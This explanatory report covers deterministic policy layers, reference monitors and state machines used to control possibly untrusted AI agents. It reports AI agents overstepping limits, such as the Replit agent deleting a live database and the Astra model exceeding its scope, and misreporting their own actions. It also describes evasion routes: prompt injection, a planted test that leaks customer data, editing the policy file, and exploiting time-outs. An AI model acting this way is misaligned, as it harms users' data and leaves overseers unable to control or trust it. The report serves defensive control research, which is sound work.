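# Deterministic policy layers as trusted components in the control of possibly untrusted AI agents

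## AI agents that may be untrusted, and the checks placed around them

A deterministic policy layer is non-learned software that sits between an AI agent and its tools and uses written rules to allow or deny each action. Operating systems have used fixed rules for decades to decide which programs may open which files. The same approach is useful for agents because an agent can delete a database or send a payment, and developers cannot yet reliably establish that its underlying model will stay within its task. The hope is that the layer can serve as a trusted component, meaning one that safety can depend on even though the model may be untrustworthy.

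### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, together with the program that runs it. That program, which developers often call the harness, holds the passwords, the network connection and the access to files.

The agent works in a loop. The program sends the model a text containing the task, standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each available tool. The model replies with text that may include a tool call, a structured request for an action, such as `read_file(path="billing/invoice.py")`. The program recognises the format, runs the matching ordinary code and adds the result, here the file's contents, to the model's next input. The model then makes another call or finishes with an answer for the user. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a survey of how developers set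 and enforce rules for such systems, also includes a memory in its description of an agent, a store of earlier exchanges and facts that the agent can use later.

Before the program executes a model's request, it can check the requested tool's name and arguments and refuse the request.

The user's instructions, the company's rules and the contents of web pages all reach the agent's model as text, and the model can't reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this weakness by planting instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a page of software documentation might include an instruction for any agent reading it to send its files to an outside address. Developers try to teach models that some instructions outrank others, but models don't reliably follow this ranking even between the system prompt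 and an ordinary user's message, according to a 2026 benchmark by McCauley and colleagues that Baracaldo cites.

### A rule in a prompt and an enforced rule

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its prompt, but the agent may not obey it. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems, and had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that it still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the rollback function would not restore the data, but this was wrong, and he recovered the data by hand.

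When Lemkin questioned the agent, it apologized and wrote that it had panicked at empty query results. That explanation is also generated text, so it is weak evidence about the cause. Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which real users depend on.

Baracaldo blames the loss on what she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which the developer states a rule in the system prompt, or shows the model examples of good and bad behaviour, and relies on the model to comply. This makes a forbidden action less likely but still possible, because the surrounding program will execute the command if the model issues it. Replit's repairs fit this diagnosis. Masad announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, so that an agent working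 on one should no longer be able to damage the other, whatever it has read or concluded. The company also improved its rollback systems, which help after a deletion but do not prevent one.

Small failure rates add up over long tasks. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each of 1,000 independent opportunities. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. That may be tolerable for a rule about tone, but it plainly isn't for a rule about deleting the production database.

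These failures can also occur without an attacker. Baracaldo cites *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), in which Jha and colleagues exposed agents to harmless errors such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs with a simulated error, the agent then did something dangerous, such as exploring systems without authorization or subverting access controls. In more than half of these cases, it never told the user. Because the errors were simulated, the figure does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but it suggests that a mundane obstacle can be enough to make an agent exceed its instructions.

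Written instructions are still useful, because an agent that has the rule in its prompt will take it into account when planning and waste fewer attempts. Baracaldo accepts prompts as guidance but objects to treating them as enforcement when something firmer is available.

A deterministic check is firmer. It is a non-learned test that gives the same verdict whenever it is given the same facts and written rules. To enforce a freeze, such a check could look up whether the freeze is on and whether a command would change the production database, and refuse the command if both are true. The model's reasons, however persuasive, don't affect the verdict because the check doesn't take them as input. A deterministic check can still be wrong, since a badly written rule produces the same wrong verdict every time.

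A deterministic policy layer is the set of these checks and the state they keep, such as whether a freeze is on. Every tool call must pass through it. The policy is the set of written rules that the layer enforces, whereas in reinforcement learning "policy" means the behaviour a model has learned. Computer security has long used the term "reference monitor" for a checker that is always invoked, cannot be tampered with and is small enough to analyse.

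Some rules are hard to write down that exactly. Baracaldo gives the example of content moderation. A few lines of code can enforce a list of forbidden words, but enforcing "prevent hateful speech" takes a model trained to recognise such speech. A trained model that judges whether another model's actions are acceptable is called a learned monitor. Google DeepMind uses learned monitors on its own agents. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) describe AI "supervisors" that review a working agent's reasoning, plans and actions, and can step in to block a harmful action. A learned monitor can take in context that no list of rules covers, but its verdict is a learned judgement and carries no guarantee. Baracaldo advises using hard enforcement wherever the rule is definite enough, and accepting the softer kind elsewhere. Protecting a production database is clearly a case for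 hard enforcement.

### Why developers plan for untrusted models

The Replit episode looks like a blunder and can be explained without bad intent. Most trouble with agents seems to be of this kind. Shah and Flynn report that Google DeepMind ran a monitoring system on a million coding-agent tasks, and that most of the events it flagged did not come from adversarial intent. Often the agent had misread the request or was overeager to reach the user's goal.

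An untrusted model is one whose good intentions nobody has established, so safety must not depend on them. Calling a model untrusted does not imply that it is malicious. The main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model might behave well for as long as that served its goals, so a clean record would be poor evidence of its aims. AI control is the effort to keep outcomes acceptable even if the model is working against its operators. Shah and Flynn treat untrusted agents as potential "insider threats", comparable to a rogue employee who already has access to the office.

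The precaution looked less theoretical after September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. The article also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that internal tests found more deception than in the model's predecessor, including cases where the model did not accurately disclose actions it had taken. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model tended to go beyond the original request without checking back for directions.

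These are the same two faults the Replit agent showed, an action outside the task and then an unreliable account of it. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) concludes that an agent's user needs to know both whether it kept to its task and whether its report is reliable. The second fault matters as much as the first to anyone designing a check, because an agent's description of its own work may be false, and a check that relies on it would then be wrong too. The check has to examine the tool call itself and take its other facts from sources the agent does not control.

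The published accounts of OpenAI's Astra decision do not show that the model was scheming, and a model can misreport its work without any long-range plan. It could be reassuring that the tests caught the problem before release, but tests can only catch what a model does while it is being tested, when a scheming model would be careful. Anthropic and Meta also reported unsanctioned behaviour by their models in internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

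Developers have responded by combining several kinds of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model alignment (training a model to have the intended aims), sandboxing (running it in a closed-off environment), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. In its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment". A deterministic check likewise blocks a forbidden deletion whether the model misunderstood the task, followed planted text or had a purpose of its own. Motive can still affect how hard the agent looks for a way around the rule, since a scheming agent would have reason to keep looking after the first refusal, while one that merely misunderstood may stop there.

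### A maintenance agent

A small invented case makes the different kinds of check easier to compare. A company runs a web service and uses an agent to maintain the code. The code lives in a repository, a shared store of files that keeps a history of every change. The agent has five tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Read a file | Returns the contents of a file in the repository |
| Write a file | Creates or changes a file in the repository |
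| Run the tests | Runs the company's automatic tests on the current code |
| Make a web request | Fetches a page from an outside address, or sends data to one |
| Deploy | Puts a build into live service |

A build is the finished software produced from one particular state of the files. On an ordinary day, the agent might read a fault report, look up a library's documentation on the web, change two files, run the tests and ask for permission to deploy. This work requires all five tools, so the company cannot make itself safe just by removing the dangerous ones.

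The company has two requirements. First, the agent may read a file in the repository that holds customer data, because some repairs depend on how the records look, but the data must not leave the company. Second, a build may go live only after it has passed the tests and a person has then approved that exact build. If the agent changes a single line after the approval, the result is a different build and must be tested and approved again.

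An agent could break the deployment rule through an honest mistake. For example, it might notice a typo after the approval, fix it and deploy, sure that such a small change cannot matter. Prompt injection could lead the agent to break the rule about customer data if a documentation page contains a planted request for the file. A scheming agent might try to break either rule, and would choose a moment when the attempt looked like routine work.

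If the company puts the deployment rule only in the system prompt, the deploy tool works whenever the model calls it, and the company learns of a breach afterwards, perhaps from the agent's own report. If a deterministic policy layer holds the rule instead, the layer checks its own records whenever the model tries to deploy a build. It refuses unless they show that the build passed a test run and was later approved. Those records come from the test system and the person who approves, and the layer ignores any message from the agent saying that the tests went well.

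## What makes a check a trusted component

In the maintenance example, the layer lets a build go live only if its records show a passed test run and a later approval. If the test system wrongly recorded a pass, the layer would let a broken build through, even if the layer's own code worked correctly. Security engineers call a component trusted if the guarantee fails when that component fails. The company's test system is therefore trusted, even if it was written quickly and never reviewed. A component is trustworthy if there is good reason to expect it won't fail.

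The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A deterministic policy layer replaces the agent's model in that base. This is worthwhile only if the layer, with everything it relies on, deserves more confidence than the model.

### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out what such a layer must achieve. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a legitimate user who could write and run any program might take over the machine from inside. An agent that writes and runs code is in much the same position. Anderson proposed a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a table of permissions. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each resource,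 and entries such as "read" or "write".

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to be invoked every time, and to be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". The maintenance agent could defeat a layer that lacked any one of these properties.

If the company keeps its policy file in the same repository as its code, the agent's write tool can change the rule that restricts the deploy tool. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE, whose guarantee does not hold if the policy authorizes actions that can compromise the monitor, such as editing the policy. Whoever writes the policy has to find and forbid those actions.

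The test tool is a less obvious gap. The agent could write a test that, when run, reads the customer file and sends it to an outside address. The layer would allow both the call to write the file and the call to run the tests, and the agent would never use the web-request tool that the rule restricts. A commercial product can have the same gap. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Amazon's gateway for agents enforces its rules on all tool traffic routed through it. If the agent has another way to reach the network, the rules don't cover that traffic.

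Anderson concluded that if the monitor suspends its checks for some program, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. If the company exempts its test runs from the monitor's checks, code that the agent has just written becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Anderson showed how an existing system could fail all three requirements. Under GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that limit switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had broken into it, so it was not tamper-proof.

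### Four design principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, four of which apply directly to a policy layer.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. This restates Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, and adds a warning about reusing the results of earlier checks, since permissions may change. A layer that stored "deployment approved" after the first approval would also allow the build with the late typo fix. The layer has to compare the build it is about to release with the one the person approved, for example by a fingerprint computed from the contents. The deploy tool must then release that same build. If it fetches "the latest version" instead, it may release a build that the layer never checked.

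Least privilege means that each program gets only the permissions its job requires. The test process needs to read code and report results, but it doesn't need a network connection or the deployment password. Without them, the planted test can't send anything, even if nobody foresaw it. If the company leaves the process with access to both, any gap in the rules can allow the full damage.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses anything not expressly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks someone, who then complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. If the company gives the agent a sixth tool, for sending email, a layer that refuses by default will block it until someone writes a rule allowing it. A layer that allows by default will immediately give the agent a new way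 to send out customer data.

Amazon's gateway refuses by default. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents that run shell commands, and the policy used in its experiments allows any action that matches none of its 24 rules. This disrupts less ordinary work, but the rules must then anticipate every kind of harm. When scoring the experiments, the researchers also counted a run as allowed if the tracing software timed out. This hid no attack, since the only attack that timed out did so after Tether had blocked it. But a live system that allowed actions on a time-out would give a scheming agent a reason to submit very slow commands.

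The way a rule is written can also set the default. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a query language in which any fact that the system cannot derive counts as false. One of its example rules denies an external message if untrusted text influenced it and it carries secrets. If the system fails to record that a file was secret, the rule doesn't fire. Another rule denies a protected call unless there is an approval, so a missing record leads to a refusal. In the company's case, a lost approval record stops a deployment, which is annoying but safe, whereas a lost mark on the customer file lets the data out. The company could treat every unmarked file as confidential, but this would cause more false alarms.

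Economy of mechanism means keeping the design simple and small. An error that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use, because normal users don't try forbidden things, so somebody has to find it by reading the code. Comparing two fingerprints takes about one line of code. If the company exempted "trivial" edits from a second approval, the layer would also need code to decide which edits are trivial in every language the repository contains, and the agent could look for a harmful edit that this code misjudges.

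### Deterministic, non-learned, verified, correct

People often recommend policy layers as "deterministic" when they mean several things at once. A check is deterministic if the same facts and rules always produce the same verdict, and non-learned if its logic is ordinary program code, not set by training. It is verified if someone has proved that it meets a written specification, and correct if it allows and refuses what its owner wants it to. A deterministic check, as this report defined it earlier, is also non-learned, but it need not be verified or correct.

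| Check | Deterministic | Non-learned | Verified | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier without sampling | Yes | No | No | On some inputs |
| Random audit of one action in twenty | No | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Proved engine with a mistaken rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Short, unproved script with the right rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A frozen classifier is a trained model whose weights no longer change. It gives the same verdict on the same text if it always returns its highest-scoring answer and the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order each time. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision for its toolkit for governing agents, keeps language models out of the allow-or-deny decision so that verdicts stay reproducible and explainable, and require little enough computation to be made before every action. A small frozen classifier run locally might be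 reproducible and need little computation. But nobody can read its weights and list the commands it will pass, as one can with a short rule. Determinism doesn't solve this, and it also means that an input that wrongly passes once will pass every time.

Random audits use no learned component, but they are not deterministic. Suppose a ten-line program randomly picks 5% of the agent's actions for a person to inspect. It may pick one of two identical actions and skip the other. A single harmful act escapes inspection 95% of the time, so random audits protect the customer file poorly. If an agent misbehaves 50 times, however, the chance that at least one of those acts is inspected is about 92% (1 − 0.95^50), and the agent cannot predict which one the program will pick. Random audits are therefore good at detecting repeated misbehavior, but a rule that must never be broken needs a check on every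 action.

A verdict can also change over time without any randomness. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, so the same refund request may pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. The rule is still deterministic because the current date is one of its inputs, but this makes the clock a trusted component.

"Verified" is weaker than it sounds, because the proved engine will still enforce a wrong rule. If the company means to require an approval for *this* build, but its rule only requires that *some* build from the repository has one, the agent can deploy anything after the first approval. AWS describes a more obvious mistake, a discount rule that applies if the order quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which covers every order. Software that analyses the rules can catch this mistake, because a rule that permits everything is suspicious in any business.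 It can't detect that somebody typed a limit of 500 dollars where the company wanted 50.

### What three systems declare as trusted

The rule evaluator is often the smallest part of the trusted computing base. The stated dependencies of three research systems from 2026 differ considerably.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel to open a file or use the network. It infers simple actions such as "copy" and "upload" from that record, checks them against the policy, and then keeps or discards the changes. FORGE builds a graph showing which messages, tool calls and results may have influenced others, and evaluates its rules over that graph before each action. *Trident* (2026) divides an agent's work among three language models, one to plan, one to read untrusted text and one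 to write rules for the task. A deterministic monitor checks every output from all three.

| System | Declared trusted base | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | Kernel, system-call tracing, file-system overlay, network proxy, inference of actions, the proof checker, compiler and runtime of the Lean language | No attacks on the kernel and no escapes from the sandbox; the attacker cannot alter the monitor or its rules |
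| *Trident* | Monitor with its data store, budget meters and policy checker; the approval gateway and its interface; the administrator's root policy | An honest user, accurate descriptions of the tools, a sound logic solver, isolation between the models |
| FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues | Code that intercepts actions, tracking of influences, the monitor that evaluates the policy | The policy faithfully expresses what the user intends and permits nothing that could compromise the monitor |

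Each declared base is better read as a minimum, so ranking the systems by the length of these lists would be a mistake. Only Tether's list includes the kernel, but the other two systems also run on one, and a flaw there could defeat them as well. *Trident* lists as an assumption the soundness of its solver, Z3, the program that checks whether one policy fits inside another. If Z3 wrongly reported a fit, the guarantee could fail, so by the usual definition Z3 belongs to the base.

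In the planted test, several components have to work before any rule applies. Suppose the company uses a design like Tether's. The kernel has to keep the test process inside its disposable copy. The tracing software has to record that the process opened the customer file, even if it did so through a child process or under a second name for the same file. The network proxy, a program through which all outgoing traffic must pass, has to hold the request until there is a verdict. The inference code then has to turn thousands of low-level events into the statement that customer data is going to an outside host. The evaluator compares that statement with a rule that may be three lines long. If the tracing software missed the file, the evaluator will classify the upload as harmless even though it applies the rule correctly.

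The layer also gets facts from the tool call, and some of these come from the model. In an AWS example, platinum customers get a discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited editions. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter. The model fills in the quantity and the product types as arguments. This is safe if the discount tool acts on exactly those arguments. But if the tool looks up the order by its number and discounts everything in it, the model can leave "limited edition" off the list and the rule will allow the call. To prevent this, the company would need to take the product types from its own order database, which then becomes part of the trusted base.

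The approval interface must be trusted too. If it shows a summary that the agent wrote, the approver may approve one build while the agent deploys another. *Trident*'s interface shows the exact call, with untrusted content quoted and labelled, and an approval covers that call once. The call's arguments stay fixed from the check until the tool runs. The guarantee still assumes that the user cannot be talked into a bad decision, and *Trident* states that it does not stop an attacker from persuading the user.

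A learned component can re-enter the trusted base if policy rules depend on its output. FORGE lets policy authors call outside functions, including classifiers, from their rules. A rule such as "deny if the classifier marks this message as confidential" looks like any other, but its verdict is only as reliable as the classifier. Sistla and colleagues suggest a similar extension for harms that system calls don't reveal, and they acknowledge that the guarantees would then depend on the classifier being right. *Trident* keeps its rule-writing model out of the trusted base by checking that the model's rules stay within a root policy set by an administrator. This check guarantees only that the rules stay within the root policy, so it will accept rules that are broader than a task needs if they meet that condition.

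### Evidence that can earn trust

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that security is a negative requirement, because the designer has to show that no unauthorized use is possible, which means anticipating every threat. Failed attacks are weak evidence that a system meets this requirement. In Anderson's day, "tiger teams" tested systems by trying to break in. No team was known to have failed, but Anderson argued that if one did, the system's security would still be unknown. He wanted a proof that a model of the system was secure, followed by a demonstration that the program matched the model.

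Machine-checked proof is the strongest evidence available for the first half. A person or a program writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small checker confirms every step. Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a programming language and proof checker, to prove, for example, that adding a permissive rule to a policy can never cancel a denial, and that a refused action leaves the monitor's records unchanged. For their experimental policy, they also proved seven security properties over sequences of actions of any length, which testing could never fully cover. One of these properties is that data marked secret never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start.

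The proofs concern abstract actions, however, and assume that Tether infers those actions correctly from the system calls. The other two systems' guarantees also assume what is hardest to achieve in practice. *Trident*'s theorems assume that every tool execution passes through the monitor, and FORGE's guarantee requires that the monitor intercept every relevant action and receive accurate facts about it. These are modern versions of Anderson's requirement of complete coverage, which the engineers who connect the monitor to real tools still have to meet.

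The running program can also differ from the proved model. *Trident*'s main proofs are about a model in Lean, but its monitor is written in Python. *Trident* applies a second verification tool, Nagini, to selected Python routines, including those that enforce policies and count budgets. No proof connects the rest of the Python code to the model. Tether avoids this problem for its rule evaluator by running the same Lean definitions that the proofs are about, so its trusted base includes Lean's compiler and runtime.

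Differential testing is another way to connect a model to a program. Sistla and colleagues cite Cedar, the rule language behind Amazon's gateway, as the precedent. Cedar's developers keep a formal model that is easy to reason about and a separate implementation that is fast. A test program generates many policies and requests, runs them through both, and reports any disagreement. If n independent random tests find none, the true rate of disagreement on such inputs is, with 95% confidence, below roughly 3/n, or three in a million after a million tests. That is a strong result for ordinary traffic, but a scheming agent would not choose its inputs at random, and it might need only one input on which the two versions differ. The method also cannot find a mistake that the model and the implementation share.

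No formal model describes everything a shell command can do, so Sistla and colleagues used fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to expose errors. Their fuzzer first generates a chain of file operations, such as copying a sensitive table into a temporary file and then into a report. From this chain, it computes the verdict and security labels that should result. It then writes a shell script that carries out the chain with randomly chosen mechanisms: an ordinary copy command, a pipeline of several programs, or a direct transfer inside the kernel. Tether runs the script, and any difference between the expected and observed results points to an error in the tracing or inference.

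The researchers also had an AI agent attack Tether on ten tasks, half aimed at sending out sensitive files and half at changing protected ones. The attacks' success rate fell from 40% to 0% across three versions of Tether. One gap they fixed involved hard links, which give a file a second name. The errors they report were in the part that turns system calls into actions, which the Lean proofs do not cover, so a theorem about the rule evaluator could have been true even while the attacks were succeeding.

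The final 0% excludes attacks that used a channel Tether doesn't yet handle, such as a background process or a database query, because a second model discarded them. Fuzzing is limited in a similar way, since the generator only tries mechanisms its developers thought to include. Linux offers some ways of moving data, such as shared memory, that bypass the usual read and write calls, and Tether blocks the ones its developers know about.

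Anderson also worried about the people and tools that build the layer. He wanted staff with security clearances to write the security code in a controlled environment, and either compilers certified free of hidden "trap doors" or an independent check of their output. The equivalent worry today is that a company might ask its coding agent to write the policy layer too. Proof helps here in a way that testing doesn't, because a proof can be checked without trusting its author. Sistla and colleagues had a language model search for proofs of their policy's properties, and Lean's checker would have rejected an invalid one. People still have to read the theorem and decide whether it states the property they need.

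## Action rules and permission state machines

The simplest policies evaluate each tool call on its own. To enforce the company's deployment rule, the layer must also keep a record of which tests and approvals came before the call and whether anything has changed since then. The design of that record determines which violations by the agent the layer fails to block.

### Rules on single calls

Cedar, the policy language used by Amazon's gateway for agents, is designed for rules that don't depend on earlier requests. Each rule permits or forbids requests based on the principal (whoever makes the request), the action and the resource (the target of the action). It can also add conditions on the call's arguments or on facts such as the time. Cedar denies requests by default and allows one only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does.

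Suppose the company writes three rules. The agent may write any file in the repository, it may not write any file in the folder `policy`, and it may fetch pages from a list of documentation sites.

| Request | Permit that applies | Forbid that applies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write `billing/invoice.py` | Write in the repository | None | Allow |
| Write `policy/deploy.cedar` | Write in the repository | Write in `policy` | Deny |
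| Fetch a page from an unlisted site | None | None | Deny |

The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. Adding a permit can only expand the set of allowed requests, and adding a forbid can only shrink it. A security team can therefore add a forbid and know that it will keep blocking the requests it matches, whatever permits other teams write later.

Cedar gives the same request the same answer regardless of what happened before, and InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* notes that both auditing and automated analysis of the rules depend on this. Developers typically report that decisions take less than a millisecond, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*. The agent service built on Cedar left its trial phase in March 2026 and, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is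 now generally available* (2026), lets teams describe a rule in ordinary language and have software convert it into Cedar, though someone still has to read the result.

Rules of this kind miss harm that builds up over several calls. *Trident* gives the example of payments that each stay under a cap but together exceed it. If the cap is $5,000 per payment, an agent can send out $49,000 in ten payments of $4,900 without breaking the rule. The company's rule about customer data has the same problem. Reading the customer file and sending a web request are each harmless alone, but a request sent after the read may leak the data.

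A programmer could give Cedar the missing fact, for example through an `approved` field that the gateway fills in before it evaluates a deployment request. But other code would then have to set and clear that field at the right moments, or the late typo fix would still be deployed. That code is part of the policy layer and also needs an exact description.

### Permission state machines

A permission state machine is such a description. It is a finite automaton whose current state determines which actions the agent may take next, and it has four parts:

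- a finite set Q of states
- a start state q₀ in Q
- a set A of actions
- a partial transition function δ, which gives the next state for some pairs of state and action and has no value for the others

When the agent proposes action a in state q, the layer looks up δ(q, a). If δ(q, a) is defined, the layer allows the action and the machine moves to that state. Otherwise, the layer denies the action and the machine stays in q, so any action without a written transition from the current state is denied by default. The layer allows every action in a sequence a₁, …, aₙ only if δ(qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) is defined at each step i, where qᵢ is the state after step i.

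The idea goes back to Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which studied what a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and introduced "security automata". Schneider's definition is more general than the one above because it allows infinitely many states, several start states, and transitions that lead to several states at once. The automaton tracks the set of states it might be in and rejects the input when that set becomes empty. A permission state machine is the case with finitely many states and never more than one current state.

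Schneider's first example has two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the first state, the program can do anything, and reading a file moves the automaton to the second. In the second state, every action except sending a message has a transition, so a program that has read a file can never send a message again. The company could use this machine for its customer file, with web requests as the "send" action. That would stop the leak, but it would also stop the agent from looking up documentation after it had seen a single customer record.

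In Schneider's scheme, the monitor runs the automaton alongside the program, feeds it each step the program is about to take, and terminates the program at the first step for which the automaton has no transition. A policy layer for agents usually refuses the call and lets the agent continue. Schneider considered this variant and found that letting monitors notify the program instead of stopping it doesn't enlarge the set of policies they can enforce. That set contains only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Basin et al. (2012) point out that history-based access control, where permission depends on earlier actions, falls within this limit.

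Several state machines can run side by side, and the layer blocks an action if any of them forbids it. The company can therefore write one machine for customer data and another for deployment, and check each separately.

### The deployment machine

The company's deployment rule needs three states. In the table, each cell gives the next state, and a dash means no transition.

| State | Edit | Tests pass | Tests fail | Approve | Deploy |
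|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing (start) | Editing | Tested | Editing | – | – |
| Tested | Editing | Tested | Editing | Approved | – |
| Approved | Editing | Approved | Editing | Approved | Approved |

This machine always allows the agent to read files and fetch pages, and neither action changes the state. As before, test results and approvals reach the layer from outside the agent. If a person clicks "approve" on an untested build, the layer ignores the click because the Editing state has no transition for approval.

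The late typo fix now runs as follows:

| Step | Action | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit | Editing | Allow | Editing |
| 2 | Tests pass | Editing | Allow | Tested |
| 3 | Approve | Tested | Allow | Approved |
| 4 | Edit | Approved | Allow | Editing |
| 5 | Deploy | Editing | Deny | Editing |

The layer allows the fourth step because there is nothing wrong with fixing a typo. But the fix puts the machine in the Editing state and voids the approval, so the deployment fails because the machine has no transition from Editing to deployment. The machine is stricter than the company's rule because any edit has this effect, whatever it contains. If the agent undoes the fix, the files match the approved build again, but the machine stays in the Editing state and the company has to repeat the tests and the approval.

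If the company runs two services, it needs a separate machine for each, because with a shared machine, approving one service's build would also release the other's. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) handles this problem in an agent that books business trips. Company rules require a distance check before any booking, and its monitor tracks every route separately, so a check of Toronto–Chicago doesn't unlock a booking for Toronto–Montreal. The rules also forbid flights under 500 km, so if the monitor mixed up the routes, one short route would ban flights on all of them.

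A machine also depends on its actions matching real events. Schneider's automaton works only if its "send" action covers every way of sending a message. Similarly, the company's "edit" action has to cover every way of changing the code. If a test run rewrites a source file without using the write tool, the build changes but the machine stays in the Tested state. The company can deny the test process write access to the repository, or have the file system report every change as an edit.

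Because the number of states is finite, software can examine all of them in advance. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) do this for agents whose developers have laid out the work as a fixed graph of steps. Their program translates a rule about sequences into a finite automaton and searches every combination of graph step and automaton state. If some path breaks the rule, for example by reaching a sensitive tool without human review, the search finds it before the agent runs. All 15 sequence rules they wrote fit seven simple forms, but they chose the rules themselves, so this is only modest evidence that practical rules are simple. The company's agent picks its next tool freely, so there is no fixed graph to search and the layer has to check each call when the agent makes it.

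### Saved values and layers

The three-state machine records that somebody approved a build, but not which one. Giving each possible fingerprint its own state would make the machine far too large. *Trident* extends the state machine with registers, which save values from earlier calls. Each transition names a tool and a guard, which is a condition on the call's arguments, on whether they come from trusted sources, and on the saved values. In *Trident*'s running example, a user asks the agent to handle a caterer's email that her manager forwarded. A register saves the sender of the forwarded email, and the policy allows a reply only to that person.

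With a register, the deployment machine could save the fingerprint of the approved build and deploy only a build whose fingerprint matches. It would catch the test run that rewrites a file, even if nobody had reported the change as an edit. However, *Trident*'s language would support this for only one approval per register, because a register can receive a value only once along any path through the automaton. A guard can test a register only for equality or for membership in a list.

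These restrictions keep the policies simple enough for software to compare. An agent in *Trident* normally works under three policies at once. An administrator writes the root policy, which is broad because it covers every task in a workplace. In the example, it allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file. For each task, a language model uses the user's request to write a narrower "task ceiling", which here allows one payment. The task policy is narrower still and determines what the agent may currently do. It starts with no payment rule because the agent has not yet identified the vendor that sent the invoice.

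Before the task begins, the monitor checks that each policy fits inside the next broader one. It compares the sequences of calls that the policies allow as well as the individual calls, because a policy might allow reading Jane's email and replying to her, as the broader policy does, but wrongly allow the reply to come first. To compare sequences, the monitor begins with the two policies' start states and works through the pairs of states that they can reach together. For each transition of the narrower policy, a logic solver has to confirm that the broader policy would accept every call that the transition accepts. There are finitely many pairs, so the check always ends.

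The payment rule comes from a template that the administrator wrote in advance. The template allows one payment of at most $5,000 to an account from a vendor record on file, and it leaves the account blank. When the agent looks up the caterer in the vendor records, the monitor fills in the account it finds there. If an attacker has added a line to the email saying that the caterer's bank details have changed, a payment to the new account fails because that account comes from the email and not from a vendor record. A successful payment uses up the template. If the agent then tries to pay the caterer again, the call exceeds the ceiling, and the monitor asks the user. The user can approve calls that exceed the ceiling, but not calls outside the root policy.

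Since a register cannot be updated, it cannot hold a running total. *Trident* can still limit the total by limiting the number of payments. A rule that allows at most five payments of up to $1,000 each keeps the total within $5,000, but it also refuses a single legitimate payment of $3,000.

### Rules about the past

Drawing a machine by hand becomes awkward when there are dozens of rules. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, let the author of a policy describe the required history directly. Their monitor keeps a journal of past events and evaluates formulas over it, using three operators from temporal logic, the logic of statements about time:

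- PREVIOUS p is true if p held at the last relevant event.
- ONCE p is true if p held at some earlier event.
- p SINCE q is true if q held at some earlier event and p has held continuously since then.

If "reset" stands for an edit or a failed test run, the condition for deployment is:

(no reset) SINCE (approval and ((no reset) SINCE tests passed))

The inner part requires that nothing changed between the passed tests and the approval, and the outer part requires that nothing has changed since the approval. The formula is true exactly when the three-state machine is in the Approved state. It becomes false at the fourth step of the trace above. An author can also limit an operator to a time window or to events that concern the same customer, conversation or resource, which handles the case of the company's second service.

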